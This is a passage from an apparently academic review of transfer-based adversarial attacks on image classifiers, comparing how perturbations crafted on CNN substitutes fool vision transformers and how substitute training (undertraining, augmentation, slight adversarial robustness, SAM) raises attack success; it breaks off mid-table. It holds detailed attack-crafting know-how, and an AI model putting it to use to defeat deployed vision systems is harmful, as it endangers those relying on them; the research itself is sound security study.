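A common explanation is that CNNs rely on fine detail that ViTs mostly don't use. An attack on a CNN would then use much of its perturbation budget to change that detail, with little effect on a ViT.

Shao and colleagues connect this to the distinction between robust and non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2019. A feature here is any number f(x) that a classifier can compute from an image. With two labels, written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

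average of y · f(x) > 0

It is non-robust if an attacker can reverse that agreement within the budget:

average of [the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all permitted δ] < 0

For instance, faint stripes in an animal's fur might have an average correlation of 0.3 with the correct label. If an attacker can shift the feature by 0.5 with invisible changes to the image, the correlation falls to −0.2 in the worst case, and the feature points to the wrong label. Training for accuracy alone still encourages a network to use this feature, because it helps predict the label on ordinary photographs.

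Shao and colleagues loosely equate non-robust features with high-frequency ones because small changes easily alter edges, thin lines and noise-like textures, though the two are not the same by definition. They also assume that such patterns are specific to individual models and therefore transfer badly. Ilyas and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks learn many of the same non-robust features. In an experiment by Crawford's group, almost every example at 8/255 also affected retrained copies of ResNet-50, which supports Ilyas and colleagues for models of one architecture. Both views can hold if CNNs share fine-grained features with each other that ViTs use less.

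Tests on unattacked images give some evidence that convolutional networks and transformers use local detail differently. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*, Lin, Luo and colleagues cut photographs into equal patches and blurred a growing share of them. ResNet-50's accuracy fell sharply, while the vision transformer DeiT-B held up well. They then filled each image with copies of a single patch, which keeps the local detail but destroys the overall shape. With small patches, ResNet-50 was more accurate than DeiT-B. They conclude that both networks rely mainly on global features, but that CNNs also overfit to local patterns.

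### The filtering experiment

Shao and colleagues tested the frequency explanation by taking perturbations apart. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading across the whole picture (low frequency) to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next (high frequency). For each network, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run PGD for 40 steps on the network itself.
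2. Subtract the original image and transform the remaining perturbation into frequencies.
3. Keep only a block of 32 by 32 low frequencies, or a block of 192 by 192 high frequencies, out of 224 by 224.
4. Transform the result back, add it to the original image, and measure the network's accuracy.

The table gives accuracy for a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels. Clean accuracy comes from the full ImageNet test set and the other figures from 1,000 images.

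| Network | Type | Clean | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-32x4d | CNN | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |
| ResNet50-swsl | CNN, pre-trained on 940 million images | 81.2% | 71.6% | 2.2% |
| ConvNeXt-S | CNN with transformer features | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | patches, no attention | 73.8% | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | merges neighbouring patches, then attention | 80.1% | 75.8% | 3.1% |
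| T2T-ViT-24 | same, with more attention layers | 82.2% | 77.7% | 8.2% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | ResNet-50 features, then attention | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | plain ViT | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | plain ViT | 77.6% | 59.8% | 40.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | plain ViT | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% |

The low-frequency part of the perturbation lowers the accuracy of both ResNet50-32x4d and ViT-B/16 by about 19 points. The high-frequency part lowers the ResNet's accuracy by 74 points and the ViT's by 42. The difference persists at much larger budgets. At a budget of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, the high-frequency part leaves the ResNet with 3.5% accuracy and the ViT with 21.9%.

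ViTs are still sensitive to fine detail. The high-frequency part does more damage than the low-frequency part to all three plain ViTs, though the difference is small for ViT-L/16. It also contains 36 times as many wave patterns. Without a filter, the same attack reduces every network in the table to less than 2% accuracy, so none is robust in practice.

The experiment also does not show why the high-frequency part is weaker against the ViTs, because each network received a perturbation computed on that same network. The ViT may resist high frequencies, or PGD on a ViT may produce perturbations with less high-frequency content, so that less remains after filtering. Both would fit the idea that ViTs rely less on fine patterns, but they have different consequences for transfer. A direct test of transfer would filter perturbations computed on ResNet-50 and apply each part to a ViT's inputs. Shao's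 transfer tests used ordinary FGSM without a filter. Success was low from CNNs to ViTs and higher in the other direction, as the explanation predicts, but other explanations predict the same result.

### Mixed designs

The two kinds of mixed transformer in the table lose nearly all their accuracy to high-frequency perturbations, despite their attention layers. ViT-B/16-Res feeds its transformer ResNet-50 features instead of raw image patches, and T2T-ViT repeatedly merges neighbouring patches before the main attention layers. In both, the later attention layers receive only what these early stages pass on. Shao and colleagues argue that the early stages learn edges and lines, which raises clean accuracy but gives an attacker fine patterns to exploit. Their visualizations of what each network's first block responds to show clear edges and lines in the CNNs and very few in ViT-B/16.

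More attention layers improve robustness slightly. T2T-ViT-24 keeps 8.2% accuracy under high-frequency perturbations, compared with 3.1% for T2T-ViT-14. Both results are still much closer to those of the CNNs than to those of the plain ViTs.

Transfer attacks tend to fool mixed designs more often than plain ViTs but less often than CNNs. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM examples fooled Visformer and Swin about twice as often as the ViT. In Chen's results, MI-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 fooled the ViT on 9.4% of images and five other CNNs on 39.0% to 58.1%. The rates were 35.7% for MobileViT, which mixes convolution and attention, and 38.0% for PVT-v2, a transformer whose grid of patches shrinks with depth. An attack on a CNN's fine patterns can disturb the early stage of a mixed design, and the disturbance then reaches the attention layers.

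Other results conflict with this account. In Chen's study, Swin-B's rate of 33.0% was more than three times the ViT's, but Wu and Luo measured nearly equal rates of 7.88% for Swin-B and 6.82% for ViT-Base. Their budget was half as large, which might affect the two models differently. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood's ResNet-56 examples fooled a hybrid of ResNet-50 and ViT only 9.7% of the time, compared with 9.0% for ViT-B-16. If a convolutional first stage were enough for the attack to transfer, the hybrid should have been much easier to fool than ViT-B-16.

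### Networks that do not fit the explanation

Wu and Luo found that a CNN's adversarial examples fooled MLP-Mixer 11.58% of the time, much closer to the ViT's 6.82% than to the CNNs' average of 44.2%. The frequency explanation implies that these examples should fool MLP-Mixer easily, because it loses almost all its accuracy to high-frequency perturbations, as CNNs do. Two other designs without attention or ordinary convolution, ResMLP and gMLP, had rates of 10.92% and 11.26%.

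Wu and Luo suggest that adversarial examples made on CNNs fail on ViTs and MLP-Mixer because these networks, unlike CNNs, combine information from distant parts of the image starting in their first layers.

Big Transfer models (BiTs) are a problem for both explanations. As CNNs, they should be sensitive to fine patterns and slow to combine distant parts of the image. These are Mahmood's ImageNet results for two BiTs of different sizes:

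| Substitute | BiT-50x1 | BiT-152x4 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.3% | 24.4% | – | 23.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 54.1% | 26.8% | 89.4% | 25.9% |
| ViT-B-16 | 40.8% | 27.4% | 44.0% | – |
| BiT-50x1 | – | 24.9% | 24.7% | 9.8% |
| BiT-152x4 | 28.0% | – | 15.1% | 8.2% |

Examples made on ResNet-50 fooled the larger BiT 24.4% of the time and ViT-B-16 23.8%, so the two are about equally hard to fool from that substitute. The BiTs also make poor substitutes. Their examples fooled each other only 24.9% and 28.0% of the time, although they belong to the same family, and BiT-50x1's examples fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time. ResNet-50 is almost twice as good a substitute as the larger BiT for attacking BiT-50x1.

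The attack success rate on BiT-152x4 hardly depends on the substitute. It ranges from 24.4% to 27.4% in the table, and the rates for examples from two versions of ViT-L-16 fall in the same range. All these images were classified correctly before the attack, so errors on clean images cannot explain these rates. BiT-152x4 may mislabel about a quarter of photographs after any perturbation of this size and rough texture, whichever gradient it came from. A control with random noise would test this. A single white-box FGSM step fooled this network on only 39.1% of images, so the gradient at the original image is a weak guide to attacking it even with full access.

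### Pre-training, training method and resolution

In a typical comparison, ResNet-50 and the ViT differ in several ways besides attention. Existing results can isolate the effects of some of these differences, though usually in separate experiments.

The amount of pre-training data seems to matter little. The original ViT was first pre-trained on 14 million images, whereas Shao and colleagues list DeiT as trained without a larger dataset. DeiT was still no easier to fool in Wu and Luo's tests, where MI-FGSM succeeded on 5.86% of images for DeiT-B and 6.82% for ViT-Base. In the filtering experiment, the ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images was no less sensitive to high frequencies than the ordinary one. Pre-training on the same data also does not make adversarial examples transfer easily between two models. BiTs and ViTs were both pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, yet examples made on BiT-50x1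 fooled ViT-B-16 less often than examples made on ResNet-50 did.

The training method has a larger effect. ViT-SAM-B/16 has the same architecture as ViT-B/16, but its developers trained it on ImageNet alone with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. Under Shao's white-box PGD with a budget of 0.001, its accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 48.9% for ViT-B/16 and 28.2% for ResNet50-32x4d. Changing the ViT's training raised accuracy by 14.5 points, and switching from the ResNet to ViT-B/16 raised it by 20.7. ConvNeXt-S, the CNN with transformer features, kept 42.4%, slightly more than Swin-S with 40.0%.

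In 2021, Bai and colleagues trained CNNs and transformers under the same settings and concluded that CNNs can resist adversarial attacks about as well as transformers if they adopt the transformers' training recipe. Shao and colleagues instead chose published models that their developers had tuned separately, because a shared recipe can put some architectures at a disadvantage. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Bai's conclusion concerns direct attacks on each network, so it does not establish that matched training would remove the difference in transfer.

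Resolution alone can reduce transfer success as much as many differences between model families do. Mahmood's group found that adversarial examples from ViT-B-16 fooled ViT-L-16 89.1% of the time when it took images of 224 by 224 pixels and 39.6% of the time at 512 by 512. The two versions had the same architecture, size and pre-training data, but the 512-pixel version cuts the image into 1,024 patches instead of 196 and was fine-tuned differently. Moving a perturbation from one size to the other also requires resizing the image, which can blur or distort patterns a pixel or two wide.

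Higher input resolution did not make ViT-L-16 harder to fool from convolutional substitutes. ResNet-50's examples fooled the smaller-input version 18.8% of the time and the larger-input version 24.7%. The 49.5-point drop with ViT-B-16 as the substitute may therefore reflect how closely its examples fitted ViTs that use the same grid of patches. For the BiTs, the results do not separate input size from the other differences, so resolution may partly explain why they transfer so badly.

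The similarity of two networks' outputs also depends only loosely on their architectures. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between different networks' final scores on 100 clean images. It was 0.40 for ViT-B and DenseNet-121, but only 0.057 for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which are both CNNs. That is about the same as the 0.053 for ResNet-50 and ViT-B. It is unclear what makes this particular ResNet-50 unusual, but DenseNet-121 was the better substitute against transformers. With MI-FGSM, its examples fooled ViT-B on 16.2% of images and Swin-B on 42.1%, compared with 9.4% and 33.0% for ResNet-50.

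### Attacks built to cross families

Several research groups have tried to make a convolutional substitute behave more like a transformer while the attacker computes the gradient. Their methods change the image, the substitute's internal features or its weights.

DeCoWA, the attack by Lin and colleagues, warps the image. It places nine control points, moves them by small random amounts ξ, and bends the picture smoothly to fit. Local shapes and contours change while the object stays recognisable to a person. Because a random warp can go too far, the attack first adjusts it with one gradient step that lowers the substitute's loss:

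ξ̂ = ξ − β · ∇_ξ J(warp(x′, ξ), y)

The adjusted warp ξ̂ makes the object easier for the substitute to recognise. The attack then computes the pixel gradient of the loss on this corrected image, averages the gradients over 15 different warps, and takes an MI-FGSM step to raise the loss. As with other image transformations, averaging makes the perturbation less dependent on its exact position.

Wu and Luo's feature permutation attack (FPA) adds a step to ResNet-50 that rearranges values within some of the substitute's feature maps, rather than in the image. Each value swaps places with one of its four neighbours in the neighbour version, while values can move anywhere on the map in the random version. The step has no weights to train and needs no additional arithmetic. Wu and Luo intend it to create long-range connections, so that the CNN responds to the image more like a ViT.

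The weaker results of the random version count against that explanation. With I-FGSM, the neighbour version raised success on ViT-Base from 4.38% to 25.38%, while the random version raised it only to 16.39%, although random shuffling connects much more distant parts of the image. The comparison is imperfect because the random version acts at a later stage and permutes an average of only 6% of channels, compared with 30% for the neighbour version. Still, swapping adjacent values looks more like a small distortion than a global connection, and it may work for the same reason as DeCoWA.

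The method by Chen and colleagues, called spatial adversarial alignment or SAA, retrains the substitute. The attacker chooses a second network, the witness, and fine-tunes the substitute for one pass over the training data to match it. The loss is

L = G(x) + 0.2 · P(x) + 0.02 · [G(x̃) + 0.02 · P(x̃)]

G measures how far the substitute's output probabilities are from the witness's. P compares their predictions for each region of the image, so the substitute learns to give each region the same label as the witness does. The image x̃ is an adversarial example on which the substitute's output differs as much as possible from the witness's output for the clean image. The last two terms therefore train the substitute to match the witness on attacked images as well.

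The table below compares these methods with attacks that are not adapted to transformers. All use ResNet-50 as the substitute. The budget is 8/255 for Wu and Luo and 16/255 for the others. Lin's group reports accuracy, so the table gives 100% minus that accuracy as its success rate. This rate includes images that the victims misclassify even without an attack, which are 11.3% for the ViT and 8.5% for DenseNet-121.

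| Study | Attack | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Luo | MI-FGSM | 58.6% | 6.8% |
| Wu and Luo | MI-FGSM with FPA, neighbour version | 80.1% | 28.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | MI-FGSM | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | MI-FGSM with SAA, ViT-B as witness | 81.8% | 24.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Four combined methods | 93.7% | 55.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same four with SAA | 96.7% | 53.6% |
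| Lin and colleagues | DIM (resizing and padding) | 82.4% | 39.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | S2IM (frequency changes) | 92.9% | 59.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | DeCoWA | 96.1% | 62.1% |

FPA adds about 21 points on each victim, so it helps as much against another CNN as against the ViT, although on the ViT this is a fourfold increase. On the ViT, DeCoWA leads by only 2.7 points over S2IM, which changes the image's frequency content and also uses 15 copies per step. DeCoWA does better on average over Lin's eight transformers, leaving them with 22.0% accuracy, compared with 28.8% for S2IM. Lin and colleagues note that attacks which transfer well across model families usually also work well between CNNs.

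SAA provides the clearest test of whether a substitute needs to resemble a ViT, because the attacker can change the witness, the model with which the substitute is aligned. With MI-FGSM, aligning ResNet-50 with ViT-B raised success on ViT-B from 9.4% to 24.3%. Aligning it with DenseNet-121 raised success to 30.5%, although the fine-tuning involved no transformer. Even aligning ResNet-50 with another copy of itself raised success to 19.9%. The 24.3% result also required more knowledge than a black-box attacker would have, because the alignment used ViT-B's own predictions for individual patches.

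The location-by-location comparison, which Chen and colleagues designed to bridge CNNs and ViTs, did not help against the ViT. Success on ViT-B was 24.3% with the full method and 25.5% without the comparison. On VGG-19, the comparison raised success from 53.0% to 80.3%. Most of the benefit for the ViT may therefore come from fine-tuning on adversarial examples, which makes a substitute a little more robust regardless of which witness model it is trained to match.

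SAA also stops helping against the ViT once the attack is strong. Adding it to an attack that combined four methods (frequency changes, resizing, shifted images and momentum) raised success on DenseNet-121 by 3.0 points but lowered it on ViT-B by 2.3 points. Success on Swin-B and PVT-v2 also fell slightly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully close the gap between architectures.

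General attacks that search for flat regions of the loss do almost as well as the specialised ones. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang and colleagues combined their two measures of flatness into an attack called AFA. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, AFA fooled ViT-B/16 on 48.7% of images and DenseNet-121 on 95.1%. With Inception-v4, an older CNN that applies filters of several sizes side by side, it fooled the same ViT on 62.8%. Changing the convolutional substitute thus raised AFA's success by 14 percentage points, level with DeCoWA's result from ResNet-50, even though AFA has no component designed for transformers.

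Results vary too much between papers for a precise ranking of these attacks. S2IM with momentum reached 59.4% on the ViT in Lin's experiments, but Chen's group, which calls the same attack SSA, measured 39.2% with momentum. Clean errors explain only part of this difference, because Lin's figure is still about 54% after correcting for them.

### Transformers as substitutes

Shao's group and others reported that adversarial examples generated on ViTs transferred less well than the models' accuracy might suggest. Naseer and colleagues asked whether the cause was the ViTs' features or attacks that exploited those features badly. Their own attack treats one ViT as a collection of networks by attaching a classifier to each layer's classification token, so that the gradient covers intermediate layers as well as the final output. According to Lin and colleagues, Wei's group objected that there are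 not always enough classification tokens to build such a collection.

Later results suggest that weak attacks were a large part of the problem. Chen and colleagues tested five attacks on the same ViT-B and measured how often the examples fooled ResNet-50:

| Attack on ViT-B | How it treats the transformer | Success on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| PatchOut | perturbs a random selection of patches at each step | 27.4% |
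| MI-FGSM | uses the ordinary gradient | 41.0% |
| PNA | leaves the attention weights out of the backward pass | 45.0% |
| TGR | reduces variation in the gradient between patches | 55.6% |
| SGM | gives more weight to the skip connections | 67.6% |

ViT-B had the same weights and features in every row, but the best attack succeeded more than twice as often as the worst. SGM works here because transformers, like ResNets, have skip connections.

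Alignment, which means fine-tuning the substitute to match a second model called the witness, helps a transformer substitute much more than a convolutional one. After Swin-B was aligned with DenseNet-121, its MI-FGSM examples fooled ViT-B on 74.3% of images, up from 13.9%. Examples from ResNet-50, aligned with the same witness, fooled ViT-B on 30.5%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a transformer as the substitute and a CNN as the witness. They attribute the advantage to the transformer being stronger to begin with and the CNN contributing features that the transformer lacks.

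## How the substitute's training, size and robustness change the result

Chen and colleagues improved a ResNet-50 substitute by fine-tuning it for one pass over the data. The original training can make an even larger difference. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang and colleagues computed PGD examples from CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8/255, on ResNet-18s that differed only in their training. They then tested the examples on VGG-16s, where the success rate ranged from 15.7% to 96.6% depending on the substitute's training method.

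### Depth and size

Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised models, which learn simpler functions, made better substitutes on average. A deeper network doesn't necessarily learn a more complicated function, so their result doesn't establish how a substitute's depth affects transfer.

In the ImageNet experiments by Mahmood and colleagues, using ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-50 as the substitute changed the attack success rate on two BiT models and a ViT by at most 2.4 percentage points. The larger BiT was a worse substitute than the smaller one for attacking ResNet-50, but it is both wider and deeper, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

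Training length can also change whether a shallower or deeper substitute produces examples that transfer better. Miller and Vosoughi ran MI-FGSM on ImageNet networks with a budget of 0.05, the same as on CIFAR-10. Examples from a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced a MobileNet-v2's accuracy to 15.6%, while those from the much deeper DenseNet-121, also fully trained, reduced it to 21.3%. With substitutes from an earlier point in training, accuracy fell to 11.6% for ResNet-18's examples and 11.3% for DenseNet-121's, so DenseNet-121 was slightly more effective.

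Small substitutes can fool much larger victims. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, attacked eight large ImageNet networks from four small ones with a budget of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, averages the gradient over 20 versions of the image between black and full brightness, and adds momentum. The victims averaged 78.3% accuracy on clean images. With ordinary training, the substitutes compared as follows:

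| Substitute | Parameters | Victims' average accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 22.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.1 million | 28.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 3.5 million | 40.0% |
| ViT-Tiny/16 | 5.7 million | 40.2% |

EfficientNet-B0 was among the best of the four substitutes and ViT-Tiny among the worst, although they are almost the same size. EfficientNet-B0 had an advantage because two of the eight victims belong to its family and a third uses parts of its design. But it was also the best of the three CNNs against ViT-B/16, which is related to none of them.

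### Clean accuracy and length of training

The lower bound on transfer falls as the substitute's error rate on clean images rises. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work claiming that substitutes that generalise better produce more transferable examples. An attacker might therefore pick the most accurate network available.

Miller and Vosoughi found that a less accurate one could be much better. They saved each network after every epoch, meaning every pass through the training data, and called it fully trained at the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out images. This was always between epochs 80 and 89. An undertrained network is an earlier version with a higher loss, so by definition it does the original task less well. The best ResNet-18 substitutes for CIFAR-10 came from roughly epochs 20 to 40. The table gives the victims' accuracy after an attack computed on ResNet-18, so lower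 numbers mean better transfer:

| Victim | I-FGSM, fully trained substitute | I-FGSM, undertrained | MI-FGSM, fully trained | MI-FGSM, undertrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-18 | 22.4% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 22.4% | 2.8% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.6% | 2.1% | 15.9% | 2.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 35.4% | 5.6% | 26.6% | 5.6% |

Adding momentum to the attack lowers the victims' accuracy by 4 to 9 points when the substitute is fully trained, and by almost nothing when it is undertrained. Miller and Vosoughi argue that an undertrained network has a less curved loss with fewer poor local maxima, which would leave momentum with little to correct. The choice of substitute also mattered more than the choice of attack. ILA, then the leading attack of this kind, strengthens a finished perturbation's effect on one of the substitute's intermediate layers. The other ResNet-18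 kept about 10% accuracy against ILA on the fully trained ResNet-18, but only 2.2% against plain I-FGSM on the undertrained ResNet-18.

The table slightly overstates the benefit of undertraining, because Miller and Vosoughi picked the best intermediate epoch after seeing the results. But for every attack except one, the best epoch was the same for all victim models, so an attacker could find it by testing on their own networks.

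On ImageNet, undertraining the substitute improved transfer less reliably. With DenseNet-121 as the substitute, undertraining lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy after MI-FGSM from 17.1% to 5.3%. With ResNet-18 as the substitute, it lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy only from 24.1% to 18.3%. An undertrained MobileNet-v2 substitute was no better than a fully trained one, and it was two percentage points worse against DenseNet-121.

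A substitute's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer, because accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest score on unaltered images. Two networks can agree on every label and still differ in the loss gradients that an attack follows. Training past the best epoch for transfer still improves the labels but may add small irregularities to the loss. The substitute must have learned something about the task, since an untrained network's gradient carries no information about it. After that, more accuracy may help or hurt transfer, depending on how the developer obtained it.

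### Data augmentation

Developers often use augmentation to make a classifier more accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained substitutes with four kinds of augmentation and report that adversarial examples transferred worst from substitutes trained with the kinds that generalised best. Mixup and CutMix combined images with a probability of 10% at the weakest setting and 90% at the strongest. Label smoothing moved between 10% and 50% of the probability from the true label to the others. Cutout hid regions of up to 8 by 8 pixels in the 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 images at its weakest setting and up to 24 by 24 at its strongest.

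The victims below are VGG-16s with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, the substitute is a ResNet-18 and the attack budget is 8/255. For the ten-class ImageNette, the substitute is a ResNet-50 and the budget is 16/255.

| Augmentation of the substitute | CIFAR-10, weakest | CIFAR-10, strongest | ImageNette, weakest | ImageNette, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 71.4% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
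| Cutout | 71.9% | 53.1% | 61.8% | 56.4% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 27.6% | 43.9% | 29.3% |
| Label smoothing | 44.8% | 46.8% | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| CutMix | 37.6% | 15.7% | 35.8% | 19.3% |

Even the weakest CutMix setting nearly halved transfer on CIFAR-10. Cutout reduced transfer the least, and its weakest setting made no measurable difference. It also reduced gradient alignment the least, and it is the only one of the four methods that doesn't change the labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing the labels during training turns the substitute's gradient further from an ordinary victim's than changing the images does.

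Label smoothing made the substitute smoother on both datasets but reduced transfer, so the added smoothness did not compensate for the lost alignment. The other three augmentations mostly made the CIFAR-10 substitutes less smooth and had no consistent effect on smoothness on ImageNette.

Reduced alignment cannot be the only reason that training the substitute with CutMix lowers transfer. Alignment is symmetric, so it should fall about as much when the victim is trained with CutMix instead. Yet in the experiment with augmented victims, an ordinary ResNet-18 still fooled a CutMix-trained VGG-16 on 79.5% of images. The substitute's smoothness has a separate effect because the attacker searches only the substitute's loss. The comparison is rough, however, because CutMix may not have been equally strong in both experiments.

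Torchvision has an older and a newer set of ResNet-50 weights, trained with different recipes. If the stronger augmentation used for the newer weights acts like Mixup or CutMix, the newer ResNet-50 should be the worse substitute. This may be one reason why MI-FGSM had a success rate of only 14.5% on a ViT in the 2026 benchmark, while Mahmood and colleagues, who probably used the older weights, reached 23.8% with the best of three attacks. The two studies differ in too many other ways for these rates to measure the effect of the recipe.

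### Slight robustness

Adversarial training gives a network a different kind of robustness than augmentation does, and a small amount of it greatly improves a substitute. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) with ready-made ResNet-50s that differed in training budget, the L2 length of the largest perturbation they learned to withstand. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, changes each brightness value by about a fifteenth of one level on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack could change each value by up to 16 levels, which allows a perturbation more than 200 times as long.

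The attack used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class and with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target. It ran for 300 steps and combined momentum, random image transformations and a blurred gradient. The table gives the share of images that received the target label. The first column of results averages over eight CNN victims.

| Training budget of the substitute | Attack loss | CNNs | ViT | CLIP |
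|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | cross-entropy | 12.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | cross-entropy | 53.5% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| 1 | cross-entropy | 61.2% | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| 0 (ordinary training) | logit | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | logit | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | logit | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a transformer trained on images paired with short descriptions, and it labels an image by finding the class name whose encoding is most similar to the image's. It differs from the ResNet-50 substitute in architecture, training data and task. With the logit loss, targeted success on CLIP rose from 0.4% to 26.7% when the substitute had a training budget of 1.

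Springer and colleagues report that transfer to every CNN peaked at a training budget of about 0.1. In the table, this holds for the logit loss, but with cross-entropy, examples from the substitute with a budget of 1 fooled six of the eight CNNs more often. The larger budget also worked better against ViT and CLIP with either loss. The best amount of robustness therefore depends on the victim and the loss, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture would have to compromise. Both robust substitutes still beat the ordinary one on average with either loss.

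The researchers attribute the improvement to the features each network relies on. An ordinary network uses many easily altered patterns, some of which other networks don't use. They argue that a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. As robustness increases further, the substitute stops using some patterns that ordinary victims use, so an attack no longer changes those patterns and transfer declines.

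Targeted attacks are good evidence for shared features when they transfer, because the victim must give the altered image the same wrong label as the substitute, which general damage to the image would rarely cause. But the success rates do not show which features the networks share, and a smoother loss would also help the attacker find a perturbation that reaches the target.

### Smoother but less aligned

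Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall through smoothness and alignment. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point within a training budget r of each image, which they split into two parts:

worst loss = J(x) + [max J(x + δ) − J(x)], over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r

The part in brackets measures how much the loss can rise near the image. If the image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the slope there is zero and the rise depends mainly on the curvature:

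max J(x + δ) − J(x) ≈ ½ · λ · r²

where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. With a curvature of 8, the extra loss is 0.04 for a training budget of 0.1 and 4 for a budget of 1. Training with a larger budget thus puts far more pressure on the network to reduce its curvature. The formula is exact only for very small budgets, but the measurements agree with it: the largest curvature fell steadily as the training budget grew.

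The networks gained most of their smoothness at small training budgets and could hardly get smoother at larger ones, while their alignment with ordinary victims declined gradually throughout. Transfer therefore improves at first, when the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment, and then declines. The best training budget depended on the dataset and the attack budget.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of alignment to a shift in the training data. Many adversarial examples have fine details unlike those of any natural photograph, and a larger training budget allows more of these examples. A network trained on them would have different gradients from one trained on clean images. Zhang and colleagues measured the decline in alignment, but their explanation for it is still a hypothesis. It is compatible with the account by Springer and colleagues, because a network that does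 not use a fine pattern has almost no gradient along it.

If both smoothness and alignment matter, an attacker should look for training methods that improve one without damaging the other. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of penalising slopes at the input:

input gradient regularisation: J(x) + c · ‖∇ₓJ(x)‖

input Jacobian regularisation: J(x) + c · ‖∇ₓf(x)‖

Here c sets the strength of the penalty, and f(x) is the network's scores for all labels. The first penalty acts on the slope of the loss and the second on the slopes of the scores. These two penalties produced the smoothest substitutes. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the training method behind ViT-SAM-B/16, improved smoothness less, but only SAM networks aligned better than ordinary networks did with those from every other training method. The researchers therefore combined SAM with each of the input penalties.

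The victims are again ordinary VGG-16s, and the percentages are untargeted PGD success:

| Training of the substitute | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNette, 4/255 | ImageNette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.3% | 71.4% | 11.2% | 61.7% |
| Adversarial | 50.3% | 82.7% | 14.7% | 96.5% |
| Input gradient penalty | 55.6% | 93.2% | 21.0% | 94.7% |
| Input Jacobian penalty | 65.8% | 91.3% | 26.3% | 95.0% |
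| SAM | 64.3% | 94.1% | 22.8% | 91.4% |
| SAM and gradient penalty | 58.2% | 95.5% | 26.9% | 98.1% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 70.1% | 96.6% | 32.7% | 96.7% |

SAM combined with the Jacobian penalty is best in three of the four columns. Its advantage over adversarial training is largest at small attack budgets and almost disappears on ImageNette at 16/255. Smoothness alone does not determine the ranking, because SAM usually beats the smoother networks trained with input penalties on CIFAR-10 but usually loses to them on ImageNette.

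Adversarially training the substitute did not help against every victim. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, examples from the adversarially trained ResNet-18 fooled DenseNet-121 65.3% of the time, compared with 70.7% for examples from the ordinary ResNet-18. All the victims in these tests were CNNs and both datasets have only ten labels, so the rates may not apply to a ViT with 1,000 labels.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

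Two preprints reached apparently opposite conclusions about robust substitutes. In November 2025, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) reported in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* that the robustness of a defended substitute matters little. In December 2025, Awad and colleagues concluded that adversarially trained networks make better substitutes than ordinary ones.

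The two studies compared different kinds of substitutes. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks with full access to the model. They chose one model from each tenth of the ranking and used it to attack all the others with nine methods. For each method, the correlation between the substitute's robustness and its transfer success was between −0.5 and 0.5. Awad's group compared adversarially trained substitutes with ordinary ones. Robustness could explain a large difference in transfer success between those two groups but matter little among substitutes that are all robust already.

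The correlations are also weak evidence that robustness has no effect among the defended models. With only ten substitutes, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a real correlation of 0.5 would often go undetected.

Both studies also compared defended with undefended substitutes, so the table shows their results side by side. Fenaux's group averaged results over nine attacks, and the table uses their defended substitute with median robustness. Awad's figures are averages over four substitutes. All percentages are the victims' error rates, so the column without an attack gives their error rates on clean images.

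| Study and attack budget | Victims | No attack | Ordinary substitutes | Robust substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
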